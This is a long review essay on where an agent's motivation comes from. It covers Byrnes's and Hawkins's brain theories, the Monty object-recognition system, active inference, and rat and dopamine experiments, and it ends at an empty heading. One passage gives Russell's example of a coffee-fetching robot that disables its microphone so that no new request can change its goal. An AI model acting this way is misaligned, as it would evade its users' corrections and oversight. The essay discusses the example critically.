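*Interoceptive predictions in the brain* (2015), by Lisa Feldman Barrett and Kyle Simmons, challenges the anatomy behind Byrnes's argument. It proposes that certain regions of the cortex predict what the body is about to need. These regions send their predictions to the hypothalamus and brainstem, which adjust things like heart rate, and to another part of the cortex, which compares them with sensations from inside the body. On this account, part of what Byrnes calls the learning subsystem issues many of the instructions for regulating the body, and what he calls the steering subsystem helps carry them out.

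This makes the learner and the motivator harder to tell apart, but motivation may still come from the same source. The animals that warmed up before their daily ethanol had to learn when to warm up, but they didn't have to learn their normal temperature. Byrnes's Thought Assessors already make predictions of this kind, which the steering subsystem corrects. The cortex could therefore do most of the day-to-day regulating with set points from the genome. Kiverstein and colleagues themselves treat a core temperature of 36.5 to 37.5 °C as an inherited expectation.

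The proposal would weaken the strong reading more if the set points were mixed in with learned predictions in the cortex. They would still come from the genome, so in a machine an engineer would specify them. But they would not be separable from the learned predictions, so an engineer who copied the design could not replace them without disturbing what the machine had learned about its own workings.

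### Specifying a preference or influencing it

Even when nobody writes down an agent's preferences, engineers choose its sensors, starting counts, learning rule and learning environment. A choice amounts to specifying motivation if the agent would develop a particular preference almost whatever it experienced. If the choice only makes that preference more likely, it influences motivation without specifying it.

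Starting counts can do either. The table shows how often an agent that follows Pólya's urn would end up preferring A to B.

| Starting counts for A and B | Chance of ending up preferring A |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 2 and 1 | 75% |
| 9 and 1 | 99.8% |

An engineer who starts the counts at (2, 1) gives the agent a slight preference for A, while starting them at (9, 1) comes close to hand-coding that preference, as long as the agent largely controls what it encounters. If the world supplied B 80 times regardless of what the agent did, even the agent that started at (9, 1) would come to prefer B.

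The training environment can also specify an agent's preferences or shape them without the designers intending it. The mountain car's designers used its training environment to specify its goal. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues chose grey walls for their room without intending their agents to like them. If they had wanted agents that liked walls, the same room would have been a way of specifying that preference, so whether an environment specifies a preference depends on what its designers know and intend as well as on what they build.

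An agent's sensors mostly limit which preferences it can have. An agent that can't tell grey from red can't prefer grey to red, but being able to tell them apart doesn't make it prefer grey.

The learning rule is the hardest of the four to classify. A defender of the hand-coded reward inference could fairly describe counting as a drive towards the familiar, the reverse of the curiosity drive that Byrnes expects engineers to include. A reinforcement learner could receive ln C(o) as its reward, with C updated from its counts, and the engineers would have written the rule that produced the reward. But the same rule made some agents seek holes and others Frisbees, so engineers could not tell from the rule alone which preference an agent would develop. If any rule that gives rise to preferences counts as a reward function, the strong reading becomes true by definition, and it no longer implies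 that engineers decide the machine's preferences.

The strong reading therefore fails for these designs. The counting agents have a table that engineers could replace, but engineers did not write its contents. The agent that imitates an expert has preferences that nobody wrote for it, and they are partly knowledge about engines and slopes. Clark's predictive brain has no table to replace. This does not make such designs likely to describe the whole brain. An animal that learned to prefer whatever it met most often would come to prefer hunger during a famine and starve, so it would benefit from having some preferences fixed in advance by evolution. Engineers who want a useful machine have a similar practical reason to fix some preferences, but the theory does not require them to.

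On the weak reading, some content about what to pursue must come from outside the learner. This easily holds for agents that copy an expert. For agents that count, it depends on what "content" means. The weak reading holds if content includes a general rule such as "prefer the familiar", which the designers supplied. It fails if content means only preferences between particular things, such as walls over floor tiles, because the agents acquired those from their own experience. The broader meaning preserves the inference, but it leaves engineers responsible for a rule whose results they may not be able to foresee.

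## Cortical-column theories and the motiveless world model

Jeff Hawkins, the computer entrepreneur who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, holds that the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, is responsible for intelligence but has no preferences. In his theory, the neocortex learns how the world is arranged, and older parts of the brain supply motivation. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would therefore get a machine with a great deal of knowledge but no goals. Designers could add whatever motives they liked or leave them out. The theory separates motivation from knowledge more sharply than actor-critic learning or active inference does.

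### One circuit, copied many times

The theory builds on a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle that mammals became intelligent by copying one small circuit, the cortical column, over and over. Neighbouring neurons in the neocortex tend to share inputs and connect densely with one another, which suggests that they work as a unit. In the *Jeff Hawkins* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hawkins estimates that a human brain has about 150,000 columns and compares them to grains of rice stacked next to each other.

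Hawkins thinks every column runs the same learning algorithm. The human neocortex expanded within a few million years, which was enough time to copy a circuit but probably not to evolve many new ones. People can also program computers and make ice cream, which evolution can't have prepared them for. The neocortex isn't completely uniform, since some regions contain cell types that others lack. Even complete uniformity wouldn't show that motivation lies outside the neocortex, because every column might learn preferences along with facts.

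In many theories of vision, early regions detect edges and textures, and only the last regions in a long chain recognise whole objects. Hawkins proposes that each column learns whole objects by itself. It stores them in a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object, which records where each feature lies in relation to the others. A column that receives signals from one fingertip feels only a small patch of a mug at a time. As the finger moves, the column works out which patch comes next:

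new location on the mug = old location + movement of the finger

The column first rotates the movement to match the mug's orientation. If the mug is lying on its side, a finger that slides 4 centimetres to the right may have moved 4 centimetres from the rim towards the base. The column then compares what the finger feels with the column's stored record of that spot. Hawkins suggests that people use reference frames even for abstract subjects such as mathematics, but the working system based on his theory has so far handled only physical objects.

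Columns combine their conclusions by voting. Suppose one finger touches a rim that could belong to a mug or a bowl, and a second finger, a few centimetres away, touches a curved bar that could belong to a mug or a suitcase. Each finger's column sends the other column its list of candidates and where the other finger would have to be on each one. Only a mug fits both, so both columns settle on a mug. The vote identifies the object and its orientation, but it doesn't rank objects or outcomes as better or worse.

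Prediction has a narrower role here than in active inference. If a bottle cap turns the opposite way from what Hawkins expects, he updates his model of the bottle. He describes prediction as a property of the model and the way it corrects itself, but not as its goal. A failed prediction therefore prompts the neocortex to learn, whereas in active inference it can also prompt action.

### A map with no destination

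In his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins compares the neocortex to a map, which can show how to reach a place but "has no motivations on its own". The same map could help someone deliver medicine or plan a burglary.

1. An older part of the brain announces that it is hungry.
2. The neocortex reports two places that had food in the past. One route follows a river, and the other crosses an open field where tigers live.
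3. The neocortex gives this report "calmly and without value".
4. The older part associates tigers with danger. It releases cortisol and other chemicals, which in effect order the neocortex to drop whatever it was just thinking.

Hunger starts the search and fear rules out one of the results, and both come from outside the neocortex. In active inference notation, the neocortex would hold the world model (A, B and D) and the older brain would hold the preferences (C). The conversation doesn't explain how a brain area with no concept of a tiger could recognise the neocortex's word for one. Byrnes's Thought Assessors are meant to solve this problem.

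Hawkins accepts that people have innate motives. In the podcast he says that other parts of the brain are heavily involved in emotion, greed and support for other people, and that he leaves them aside because he studies the neocortex. But he argues that a machine need not have such motives. He writes that we would have to "go out of our way to design in motivations". He expects designers to do so for some jobs, such as construction on Mars, so that the robots don't lie in the sunlight all day.

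Hawkins's theory therefore supports the strong reading of the hand-coded reward inference for any machine that has motives. Engineers would choose those motives and could replace them without changing the map. But Hawkins and Byrnes disagree about whether a brain-like AGI must have motives at all, because Hawkins considers the map intelligent without them.

The boundary between old and new brain is the weakest part of this argument. The basal ganglia, thalamus, hippocampus and cerebellum, which Hawkins counts as old, also contribute to human thought and language. Birds have no layered neocortex, but they have a related structure called the pallium. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared birds and primates with similar numbers of neurons in these structures and found no obvious difference in intelligence.

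Byrnes thinks Hawkins is broadly right but draws the boundary of the learning subsystem differently, including the striatum, part of the basal ganglia, along with the cortex. When someone wants to get out of debt, Byrnes thinks that connections in the cortex store what debt means and connections in the striatum store the wish to escape it. A machine with only a neocortex would then lack learned desires as well as innate ones such as hunger and fear, and its designers would have to replace both.

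### How Monty recognises a mug

Monty, a program named after Mountcastle, is the first working system based on the theory. The Thousand Brains Project, a research organisation that grew out of Numenta, develops it. Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins explained the design in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), and Leadholm, Clay and colleagues measured Monty's abilities in *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025).

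Monty has three kinds of component. Sensor modules turn camera data into short messages, each giving the location and orientation of a small patch of surface, along with features such as its colour. Learning modules, which correspond to cortical columns, build models from these messages. The motor system moves the sensors.

1. After the first observation, it lists the places on known objects that could have produced it, and works out how each object would have to be turned.
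2. The sensor moves, and the module moves each guess by the same amount within that object's reference frame.
3. The module compares the new observation with what it has stored at each guessed location. A match adds evidence. A mismatch in shape takes evidence away, but a mismatch in colour doesn't, because the designers wanted Monty to rely mainly on shape, as people do.
4. When one guess leads all the others by a set margin, the module stops and reports it. If this hasn't happened after a fixed number of steps, such as 500, it reports whichever guess is ahead.

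A module can also choose where to look next. It takes its two leading candidates, lines up their models and finds the most revealing point:

next point = the point on the first object that is furthest from its nearest neighbour on the second

Suppose the candidates are a mug and a soup can of the same width, and the mug's handle sticks out by 3 centimetres. The tip of the handle is 3 centimetres from the nearest point on the can. Points on the mug's side coincide with points on the can's side, so they score close to 0. Monty therefore looks where the handle should be.

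This formula does not favor mugs over cans. It directs Monty to look wherever it can best tell the candidates apart, much as the animal with no preference for food looked at the lamp. Leadholm and colleagues call this policy innate, and they wrote it into the program along with the rule for when to stop. Monty's models contain no aims, but the system as a whole aims to identify what is in front of it.

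### Where Monty's goals come from

When a learning module picks a new viewpoint, it sends the motor system a goal state, a message describing where a sensor should be and which way it should face. The developers have since shortened the term to "goal", as they announced in *State -> Message, GoalState -> Goal*. Under the new definition, sensor modules can send goals too.

Every learning module has its own goal generator. In *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a discussion on the project's forum, a developer says the team does not expect any single region, such as the prefrontal cortex, to hold all the brain's model-based plans. A complex task would pass from one module to another. For example, a module that models the day's plans might start by setting the goal of making coffee. Modules that model the kitchen, the coffee machine and its power button would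 then take over in turn, until one produced a goal the motor system could carry out, such as moving a finger to the button.

This scheme explains every goal except the highest one. The system presses the button to start the coffee machine, and starts the coffee machine to make coffee, but the highest goal can't be derived from another goal in this way. Clay and colleagues put an "innate requirement" at the top. In an animal, this could be thirst. In an AI, designers would have to build the requirement in or arrange for a user to supply it. This fits the third step of the hand-coded reward inference, that something outside the learner must supply the evaluation, although a requirement need not be a numerical reward.

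Monty has no reward signal for choosing its actions. The Thousand Brains Project's *Long-Term Goals and Principles* doesn't include reward among the project's core principles, such as voting, reference frames and continual learning. But Leadholm and colleagues accept that there is ample evidence for reinforcement learning in the brain, and Clay and colleagues expect future versions of Monty to use it. According to the project's *Learn Policy using RL and Simplified Action Space*, learning through rewards "will become important" once Monty has complex policies that change the world. In May 2026, the project's *Motor System Improvements* still listed reinforcement learning among the features to add, along with dividing goals into subgoals.

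Monty has managed without reward partly because its job is recognizing objects. An object is either a mug or not, so evidence alone can guide the search. This becomes a problem when several modules send goals at once. The 2025 version follows the goal with the highest confidence, which is the evidence for the module's leading guess divided by the number of observations the module has received. If one module had a confidence of 0.9 that it had found the coffee machine and another had a confidence of 0.6 that a pan was on fire, Monty would attend to the coffee machine.

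Leadholm and colleagues describe confidence as a simple heuristic for how important a goal is. It works well enough when every module is trying to identify the same object. To put the fire ahead of the coffee machine, Monty would need some measure of how much fires matter, and evidence about coffee machines would not provide one. The Thousand Brains Project's *Open Questions* lists how the motor system should choose among goals as an unsolved problem.

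### What Monty learned without reward

Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on 77 household objects. It learned each object from 14 angles, corresponding to the six faces and eight corners of a cube. During learning, the researchers gave it each object's identity and orientation. The table shows how well it then recognised the objects. The orientation errors are only for objects it identified correctly.

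| Test condition | Objects identified | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar angles | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar angles, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New angles | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New angles, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| New angles, noisy sensors, every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

Monty's training included no noise or false colours, so the result in the last row is impressive. Many of the objects would be hard for a person to tell apart by shape alone.

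The researchers also compared Monty with vision transformers, a standard type of image-recognition network. They kept Monty's sensor in one place so that neither system could look behind an object. After a single view of each object, Monty identified about 50% of them from new angles, compared with about 30% for a transformer that started from random weights and 1.3% for guessing. A transformer pretrained on 14 million images classified objects about as well as Monty but was worse at judging their orientation.

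When the systems learned one object at a time, the pre-trained transformer overwrote what it had learned before, while Monty forgot very little. Monty's training also took about 528 million times less computation. But nearly all of the transformer's computation went into general training on those 14 million images, which would also help with other tasks.

Monty performed only slightly better when it chose where to move its sensor to tell candidate objects apart. A version that felt its way along surfaces identified 95.6% of objects in a median of 30 steps without this policy, and 96.4% in 28 steps with it. Adding learning modules that could vote reduced the number of steps much further, with little change in accuracy.

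These results show that a program can learn useful models of objects without reward. Leadholm and colleagues compare this to the psychologist Edward Tolman's experiments, in which rats learned the layout of a maze before there was any food in it. Byrnes also holds that the cortex can learn to predict its inputs without reward, so the program's results don't favour Hawkins's theory over his.

They also don't cover the cases on which the two disagree. Monty's objects were isolated and stationary. It didn't have to handle objects made up of other objects, or take actions that changed anything. Even reaching a chosen viewpoint required no planning, because the simulator moved the sensor straight there.

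### The Judge

Byrnes credits Hawkins with first interesting him in the idea that neuroscience could lead to AGI, and he agrees that goals are separate from intelligence. But he objects that someone will want the machine to do something. He redraws the conversation about tigers as two boxes, with the neocortex proposing plans and a Judge in the older brain approving or rejecting them. Engineers who build a useful machine on this pattern have to decide what goes in the Judge.

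Byrnes doesn't expect the Judge to understand the world as well as the neocortex does. A Judge that intelligent would need motives of its own, so engineers would have the same problem one level up. He therefore assumes they would write the Judge as a fairly simple program, which creates a difficulty about subgoals.

Suppose a robot has to build the infrastructure for a colony on Mars. The colony needs an oxygen machine, the machine needs a gear, and the gear needs a lubricant that nobody packed. As the robot's neocortex generates ideas for making the lubricant, the Judge has to favour the promising ones, even though it has no concept of a lubricant. Byrnes's solution is for the Judge to learn to value what leads to something it already values, as a critic learns to value a light that comes before juice. Once the Judge values the colony, it can learn to value the oxygen machine, then the gear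 and then the lubricant. It doesn't need to understand any of them, because it stores only which patterns of activity in the neocortex are good.

Byrnes originally thought that the basal ganglia did this, but later concluded that other areas take part too. The mechanism lets a simple Judge guide complicated thoughts, but it also creates a second set of values that can diverge from the first. Byrnes gives Hawkins as an example. Hawkins's book has a subsection on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and he approves of it doing so.

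If people can resist their innate urges, Hawkins's theory leaves it unclear what motivates them to do so, because a world model, like a map, has no motives of its own. Byrnes traces both the urge and the resistance to innate drives. On his account, the thought of eating sweets may be attractive while the thought of being someone who can't resist them is unattractive, and the second reaction probably comes from a social drive.

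The Judge could be a neural network trained to recognise good plans instead of hand-written code. Byrnes accepts this, but he asks what examples would teach it, for instance, which plans leave people able to correct the machine. Like the trained image classifier he allows in the steering code, such a Judge would still be engineer-specified if its designers fixed it before the machine started learning.

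### Whether hard thinking needs value signals

All this concerns machines that act, but Byrnes has another argument that would apply even to a machine that only answered questions. He proposes that the cortex contains many small predictive models, which gain influence when they predict correctly and also when they lead to reward. Without reward, they would gain influence only by predicting correctly.

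The problem is that some predictions make themselves true. Someone stuck on a geometry problem might predict "next I'll draw a diagram" or "next I'll think about lunch". Either prediction comes true if the brain settles on it, so the two can't be ranked by accuracy. To learn that drawing diagrams helps and thinking about lunch doesn't, the person needs a signal about the results. Byrnes thinks a system without such a signal could still answer questions when the answer comes straight to mind, but would struggle to learn strategies such as breaking a problem into parts or giving up on a dead end. He is sceptical but not certain, and says he wouldn't discourage others from trying to do without rewards.

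A defender of Hawkins could accept that thinking needs value signals and still deny that it needs permanent motives. Just as a map works for any destination, a planner could judge its thoughts by whether they helped with the task its user had just set. It might favour diagrams because they had often led to finished proofs, yet have no preference about which theorem it proved. Engineers would write a test for whether a task was complete.

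This defence answers the argument about diagrams and lunch well, but it is weaker against an example that Byrnes takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot has to fetch coffee, and its owner is about to ask for tea instead. The robot predicts that it will stop trying to fetch coffee once it hears the request. Its Judge still scores plans by whether they end in coffee, so switching off the microphone scores better than listening.

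Hawkins thinks a machine is unlikely to accept one request and ignore the next, because designers would have no reason to build it that way. Byrnes replies that a machine could do this without being designed to, since pursuing the first request can lead it to ignore the second. A machine that took its goals from users would therefore need at least one lasting preference, for staying open to new instructions. Its designers would have to provide that preference, because it could not come from the current task.

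### Mice, patients and language models

Animals without dopamine offer a partial test. Richard Palmiter's laboratory at the University of Washington engineered mice that cannot make dopamine. They hardly move, and they starve unless they receive L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. In one experiment the researchers gave them caffeine instead, which made them active enough to explore a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. When the mice later received L-dopa, they showed that they had learned where the food was.

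This result supports Hawkins's separation of knowing from wanting, because the mice learned the location without the dopamine that would make them seek it. It also counts against the stronger idea that a brain can learn about rewards only through actor-critic learning with dopamine. But the mice may have had other signals of value, and remembering which way to turn is much simpler than geometry.

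In people, damage to the basal ganglia can remove the impulse to think. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients with damage on both sides of the brain. These patients would sit for hours doing nothing, and they said their minds had been blank. When somebody questioned them or gave them a task, they could respond well, and some scored normally on intelligence tests.

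These patients resemble Hawkins's map more closely than any machine does. They kept their knowledge and much of their ability to reason, but other people had to give them goals. Their cases also support the defence that goals can be supplied one task at a time. However, their damage was partial, and they had spent decades learning to think with intact basal ganglia. Their cases show that people can keep much of their intelligence after losing most of their initiative, but not that anyone could become intelligent without it.

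Language models raise the same question on a larger scale. A model that learns only to predict text acquires grammar, factual knowledge and some ability to reason, which is more than many people expected from prediction. But the people who wrote the text had already chosen which thoughts were worth having. Published proofs, for example, include mathematicians' work on the problem but leave out their unrelated thoughts. This fits Byrnes's view that language models get most of their abilities by imitating people. The leading models of 2026 can carry out long technical projects, but their developers follow the predictive training with reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these models' success how far prediction alone would go.

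A 2025 experiment by the Chinese company DeepSeek helps to separate the two stages. DeepSeek took a model trained on prediction and used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from about 16% to over 70%. It also began to write longer solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Byrnes says a system can't easily learn strategies of this kind from prediction.

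Other evidence suggests that the ability was partly there already. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University found in 2025 that models trained only on prediction can, given enough attempts, solve as many problems as versions with reinforcement learning, and sometimes more. Even a model with only a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. Somebody still has to pick out the correct attempt, so selection by results remains necessary even if the model learned nothing new from the reward.

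The evidence on the whole favours Byrnes on hard thinking, which seems to need some signal that separates useful thoughts from useless ones. But DeepSeek's signal mostly checked whether an answer was right, and a program can do that without caring about human welfare or anything else beyond the current problem. This supports Hawkins's defender on a different point, that the value signals thinking needs can be much narrower than an animal's motives.

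### Columns that learn what to do

Other theories built on repeated cortical circuits treat the neocortex as more than a neutral map. In *A sensory-motor theory of the neocortex* (2024), the neuroscientist Rajesh Rao proposes that every cortical area has two networks. One predicts how an action will change a situation, and the other, called a policy, picks the action. Actions can be abstract. A higher area might select "go to the kitchen", which would change the predictions and policies in the areas below it. Those areas would then select simpler actions, such as walking to a door, and so on down to movements the body could make.

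Hawkins and Rao both draw on the finding that cells in nearly every part of the neocortex, including areas usually described as sensory, send signals to regions that control movement. In Monty, a module derives a goal from its models as needed. In Rao's theory, cortical areas also store learned ways of acting, so the neocortex contains habits as well as knowledge.

In Rao's simulations of navigation, the policies learn these habits from a reward for reaching a goal. The reward could still come from outside the neocortex, as it does in Byrnes's theory, and engineers could replace it. But habits learned under the old reward would persist after the change, as they do in an actor-critic learner. In Rao's theory, they would be spread across every area of the neocortex.

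The Thousand Brains Project's plans would take Monty some way in this direction. To pinch something, Monty might at first move its thumb and finger one at a time, planning each movement from its models. Each successful pinch would then help train a faster policy that moves both together without planning. Such a habit has little to do with motives, but a habit of choosing one task over another would bring a preference into the part of the machine that Hawkins wants to keep free of preferences.

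## Brain experiments on which the theories disagree

A strong salty taste disgusts a rat that has enough sodium but pleases one that is short of it. Salt is therefore a good test of whether an animal's wants come from stored experience or from its present needs. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to avoid a cue for salt and then made them need salt for the first time in their lives. Rats guided by a critic that relies on stored values would have kept avoiding the cue, but these rats approached it at once.

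### Rats that wanted what had always disgusted them

Each of the 12 rats heard a sound as a metal lever slid out of the wall. A tube then squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. Sugar water followed a second lever, and nothing followed a third. After at least 50 pairings, the rats nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

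One night the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of sodium shortage. The next day they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, but they treated the other two levers as before. Several days later, when their sodium had recovered, the rats partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution since the day of the test.

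Suppose training had left the critic with V(lever) = −1. The test provided no salt, so r was 0. At the first presentation, the value would still have been −1. With a learning rate of 0.5, it would have risen to −0.5 after one presentation and −0.25 after two, so avoidance would have faded gradually without ever turning into attraction.

Adding a world model does not help if the model's values also come from memory. The rats could predict that salt would follow the lever, but every memory of that salt was unpleasant. Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the brain must predict the specific outcome (salt, not just something bad) and then work out its value from the body's current state.

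Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a factor κ, which represents the state of the brain's motivational circuits. In a simple version of their formula,

value now = learned value + ln κ

Normally κ is 1 and ln κ is 0, so a learned value of −1 stays at −1. If sodium shortage raises κ to 7.39, ln κ is 2 and the value becomes +1. But if κ applied to every cue, the sugar lever would have become more attractive too. Something must link sodium shortage to salt in particular, and the rats had never had a chance to learn that link.

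### Two explanations of the reversal

Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, places the link between sodium need and the appeal of salt in the steering subsystem. On his account, the Thought Assessors predict the same salty taste whether or not the rat is short of sodium. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then combine that prediction with the body's sodium level, and send back a positive valence if the rat is short of sodium and a negative one if it isn't.

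Keramati and Gutkin's formula gives the same reversal for sodium as for water, because a dose of sodium produces a positive reward when the body's sodium level is well below the set point and a negative reward when the level is at the set point. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies this kind of model to sodium appetite, treating the taste of sodium as a brief signal and the need for it as a lasting one.

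Active inference can explain the reversal in two ways. In the first, the rat has a fixed preference for a normal sodium level. *Allostatic Self-efficacy* treats bodily set points as prior beliefs held in "hard-wired" circuits, including some in the hypothalamus and brainstem. A rat with this preference would seek salt if it predicted that salt would restore its sodium. These rats had never felt salt relieve a shortage, so that prediction would have to be at least partly innate.

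Alternatively, the preference for the taste could change with the body's state. *Consciousness in active inference* describes preferences whose set points shift with circumstances, as when heart rate rises during an escape from a predator. For example, C(salt) might be 0.119 in a rat with enough sodium and 0.881 in a rat without it. Salt would go from 2 nats worse than no salt to 2 nats better, while the forecast that salt follows the lever would stay the same.

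The table shows what each theory predicts for the salt lever.

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Actor-critic learning with stored values only | Avoidance when the lever first appears during the shortage |
| Actor-critic learning with an innate rule for sodium need | Immediate approach |
| Active inference with one unchanging preference for each taste | Avoidance |
| Active inference with a preference that depends on the body | Immediate approach |
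| Preferences learned by counting | Growing attraction during training, before any shortage |
| Hawkins's neutral map and older brain | Immediate approach, if the older brain can recognise the prediction of salt |

The result therefore doesn't distinguish between reward and prior preference. It is strong evidence that wanting doesn't come only from stored values, and that animals don't simply come to prefer what they encounter often. The remaining explanations all require a rule that the rat did not learn by tasting salt while it was short of salt.

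Byrnes raises one doubt about this. The rats may occasionally have been slightly short of sodium while growing up, and their ordinary food probably tasted a little salty. The critics in their brains could then have learned that salt is good during a mild shortage and generalized this to a severe one. He considers this explanation less likely but worth testing.

### When a new need fails to change a plan

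Byrnes contrasts the salt experiment with one by the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. The experimenters then tested the rats when they were thirsty instead of hungry, with both devices disconnected. Rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. The others pressed it no more often than they pulled the chain.

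This result is hard to reconcile with any theory in which a planner can apply innate preferences to every outcome it imagines. The rats knew that the lever brought a drink, and their brains presumably contained an innate rule that drinking is good during thirst. A reinforcement learner that applied this rule to its predictions would have favoured the lever immediately, as would an active inference agent whose preferences (C) changed with thirst.

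Byrnes's explanation is that predictions of taste and other bodily events fade quickly with delay and distraction. The salt arrived as soon as its lever withdrew, eight seconds after the lever appeared, whereas the thirsty rats had to press a lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap to get a drink. The innate circuits would therefore have received a strong prediction of salt but hardly any prediction of a drink. The critic's general prediction of valence covers events further in the future, but the critic has to learn from experience that sugar water is good during thirst.

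Balleine's earlier work supports the idea that distance matters. Rats that had learned to get food while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. The smell of food at the flap might explain this, but a later experiment also found that previous experience of the new state mattered more for distant outcomes than for nearly immediate ones.

In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and a colleague put salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. A lever opened the salt-water door for some rats and the plain-water door for others. After drugs made the rats crave salt, both groups pressed the lever equally often. Byrnes suggests that being in the cage made the rats expect salt, which excited them, and that they pressed the lever because it was an obvious thing to act on.

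Active inference also has an account of habit. Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston (2015), in *Active Inference, homeostatic regulation and adaptive behavioural control*, propose a single scheme for responses to cues, habits and deliberate plans, in which precision sets the balance between habits and goals. A strong habit could explain why a rat keeps pressing a lever after its needs change. It is harder to see how habit explains the effect of earlier sessions of drinking sugar water while thirsty, unless those sessions also change what the rat prefers or predicts.

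If Byrnes is right, a machine with the brain's division of labour would immediately revalue outcomes whose predictions reached a rewritten reward function, but it would have to relearn the value of more distant plans. Engineers could avoid this delay by letting the planner apply the function to every imagined outcome, which the rats apparently could not do. This conclusion is tentative because Byrnes devised his explanation after the experiments and accepts that several others could fit the results.

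### Dopamine as confidence

In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge measured a marker of recent neural activity in a midbrain area rich in dopamine neurons. The marker rose by more than 450% when the salt lever appeared during a sodium shortage, but the shortage alone produced no significant rise. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, dopamine neurons responded to the taste of salt differently depending on the animal's sodium balance. But blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, left salt appetite unchanged.

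The 1997 recordings from monkeys given juice made reward prediction error the standard account of dopamine. Active inference offers a different account. In *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2014) propose that dopamine signals how confident the brain is that its plan will lead to the outcomes it prefers. This confidence is the quantity γ, which determines how reliably an active inference agent follows its best plan.

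The researchers scanned 26 people playing a game for money and analysed the results of 24. Each game began with a low offer of 9 to 35 pence. The player could accept it or wait for a possible 80 pence, at the risk of losing everything. Games lasted four or eight rounds. The players practised for an hour first, so they knew the game well when the scanning began.

The two theories often predict changes in the same direction. When the 80 pence appears, the player does better than expected and becomes more confident of a good result. The reverse happens when the offer disappears. The researchers therefore fitted a model to each player's choices and compared its round-by-round estimates of confidence with midbrain activity.

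Confidence predicted activity in the two midbrain regions that contain most of the brain's dopamine neurons. It remained a significant predictor in one of them after the researchers controlled for expected value and the money on offer, neither of which had a significant effect of its own. The active inference model also explained the players' choices slightly better than a model that only maximised expected value, with an average fit of 0.81 against 0.78 and a better fit for 21 of the 24 players.

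This is moderate support for the confidence account. Brain scanners measure blood flow and oxygen, not dopamine. A similar test for changes in confidence, which should correspond most closely to brief dopamine bursts, was not significant after correction. The game also involved little learning, so it could not show whether prediction errors teach people what to do. And in the model, confidence depends on expected value, so the two are hard to separate.

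Even if dopamine signals confidence, the brain still needs preferences for that confidence to be about. In this study, the researchers supplied those preferences by assigning them to sums of money in advance, with one setting for how strongly each player cared about the differences between sums. The confidence account changes dopamine's role, but it still requires an outside source of evaluation.

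### Learning backward from rewards

A critic learns forward, by predicting what reward follows a cue. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that dopamine helps the brain learn backward, by identifying which cues came before a reward. In *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025), Floeder, Jeong and colleagues describe the theory as a search for the causes of meaningful events.

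Suppose a tone sounds ten times and juice follows eight of the tones, with no juice at any other time. The chance of juice after a tone is 8/10. Looking backward, the chance that a tone came before a given drop of juice is 8/8, or 1. The brain can convert the backward figure into the forward one:

chance of juice after a tone = chance of a tone before juice × (number of juice drops ÷ number of tones)

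This gives 1 × 8/10 = 0.8.

The two kinds of learning should produce different dopamine responses. Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugary drops at random times with no cue and found that the dopamine response to the drops grew with experience. A standard reward prediction error should be large from the start, because nothing predicts the drops. If anything, it should shrink as the mice come to expect sugar in that place.

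Supporters of the backward account have more recently studied the speed of learning. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, mice learned more from each reward when the rewards came further apart. The total they learned over a fixed period did not depend on the number of pairings.

Suppose one mouse gets a cue and a reward every minute for an hour, and another gets them every ten minutes over the same hour. A standard critic with a learning rate of 0.05 would cover 95% of the distance to the correct value after 60 pairings but only 26% after six. Under the new rule, the two mice would learn about the same amount. A defender of prediction errors could make the learning rate depend on the time between rewards, but the standard formula gives no reason for this.

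Qian and colleagues found evidence for forward learning, which *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* disputes. They tested how extra rewards affect a learned cue. In the example, eight extra drops of juice would cut the chance that the tone came before a given drop from 8/8 to 8/16, whether or not another cue announced them. A simple backward learner should lose the same amount of confidence in the tone either way. Qian and colleagues found that unannounced rewards weakened the original cue more than announced ones did. Forward learning can explain this, because unannounced juice makes the whole setting more valuable, so the tone adds less.

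*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the mice may have treated the two cues as similar. When a second cue announces the extra juice, every drop still follows some cue, and this general association could protect the tone's learned link to juice. The reply is plausible, but it adds an assumption about how mice group cues. The dispute remains open, and standard temporal-difference models currently have more difficulty explaining the learning-speed results than these.

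Either way, something must make juice matter to the learner. A backward learner starts looking for causes when a meaningful event occurs, and a reward is the usual example. If juice mattered no more than a flicker of the lights, the learner would have no reason to look for its causes in particular. This account replaces the critic's method of learning but doesn't change the source of evaluation.

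### Dopamine signals without value

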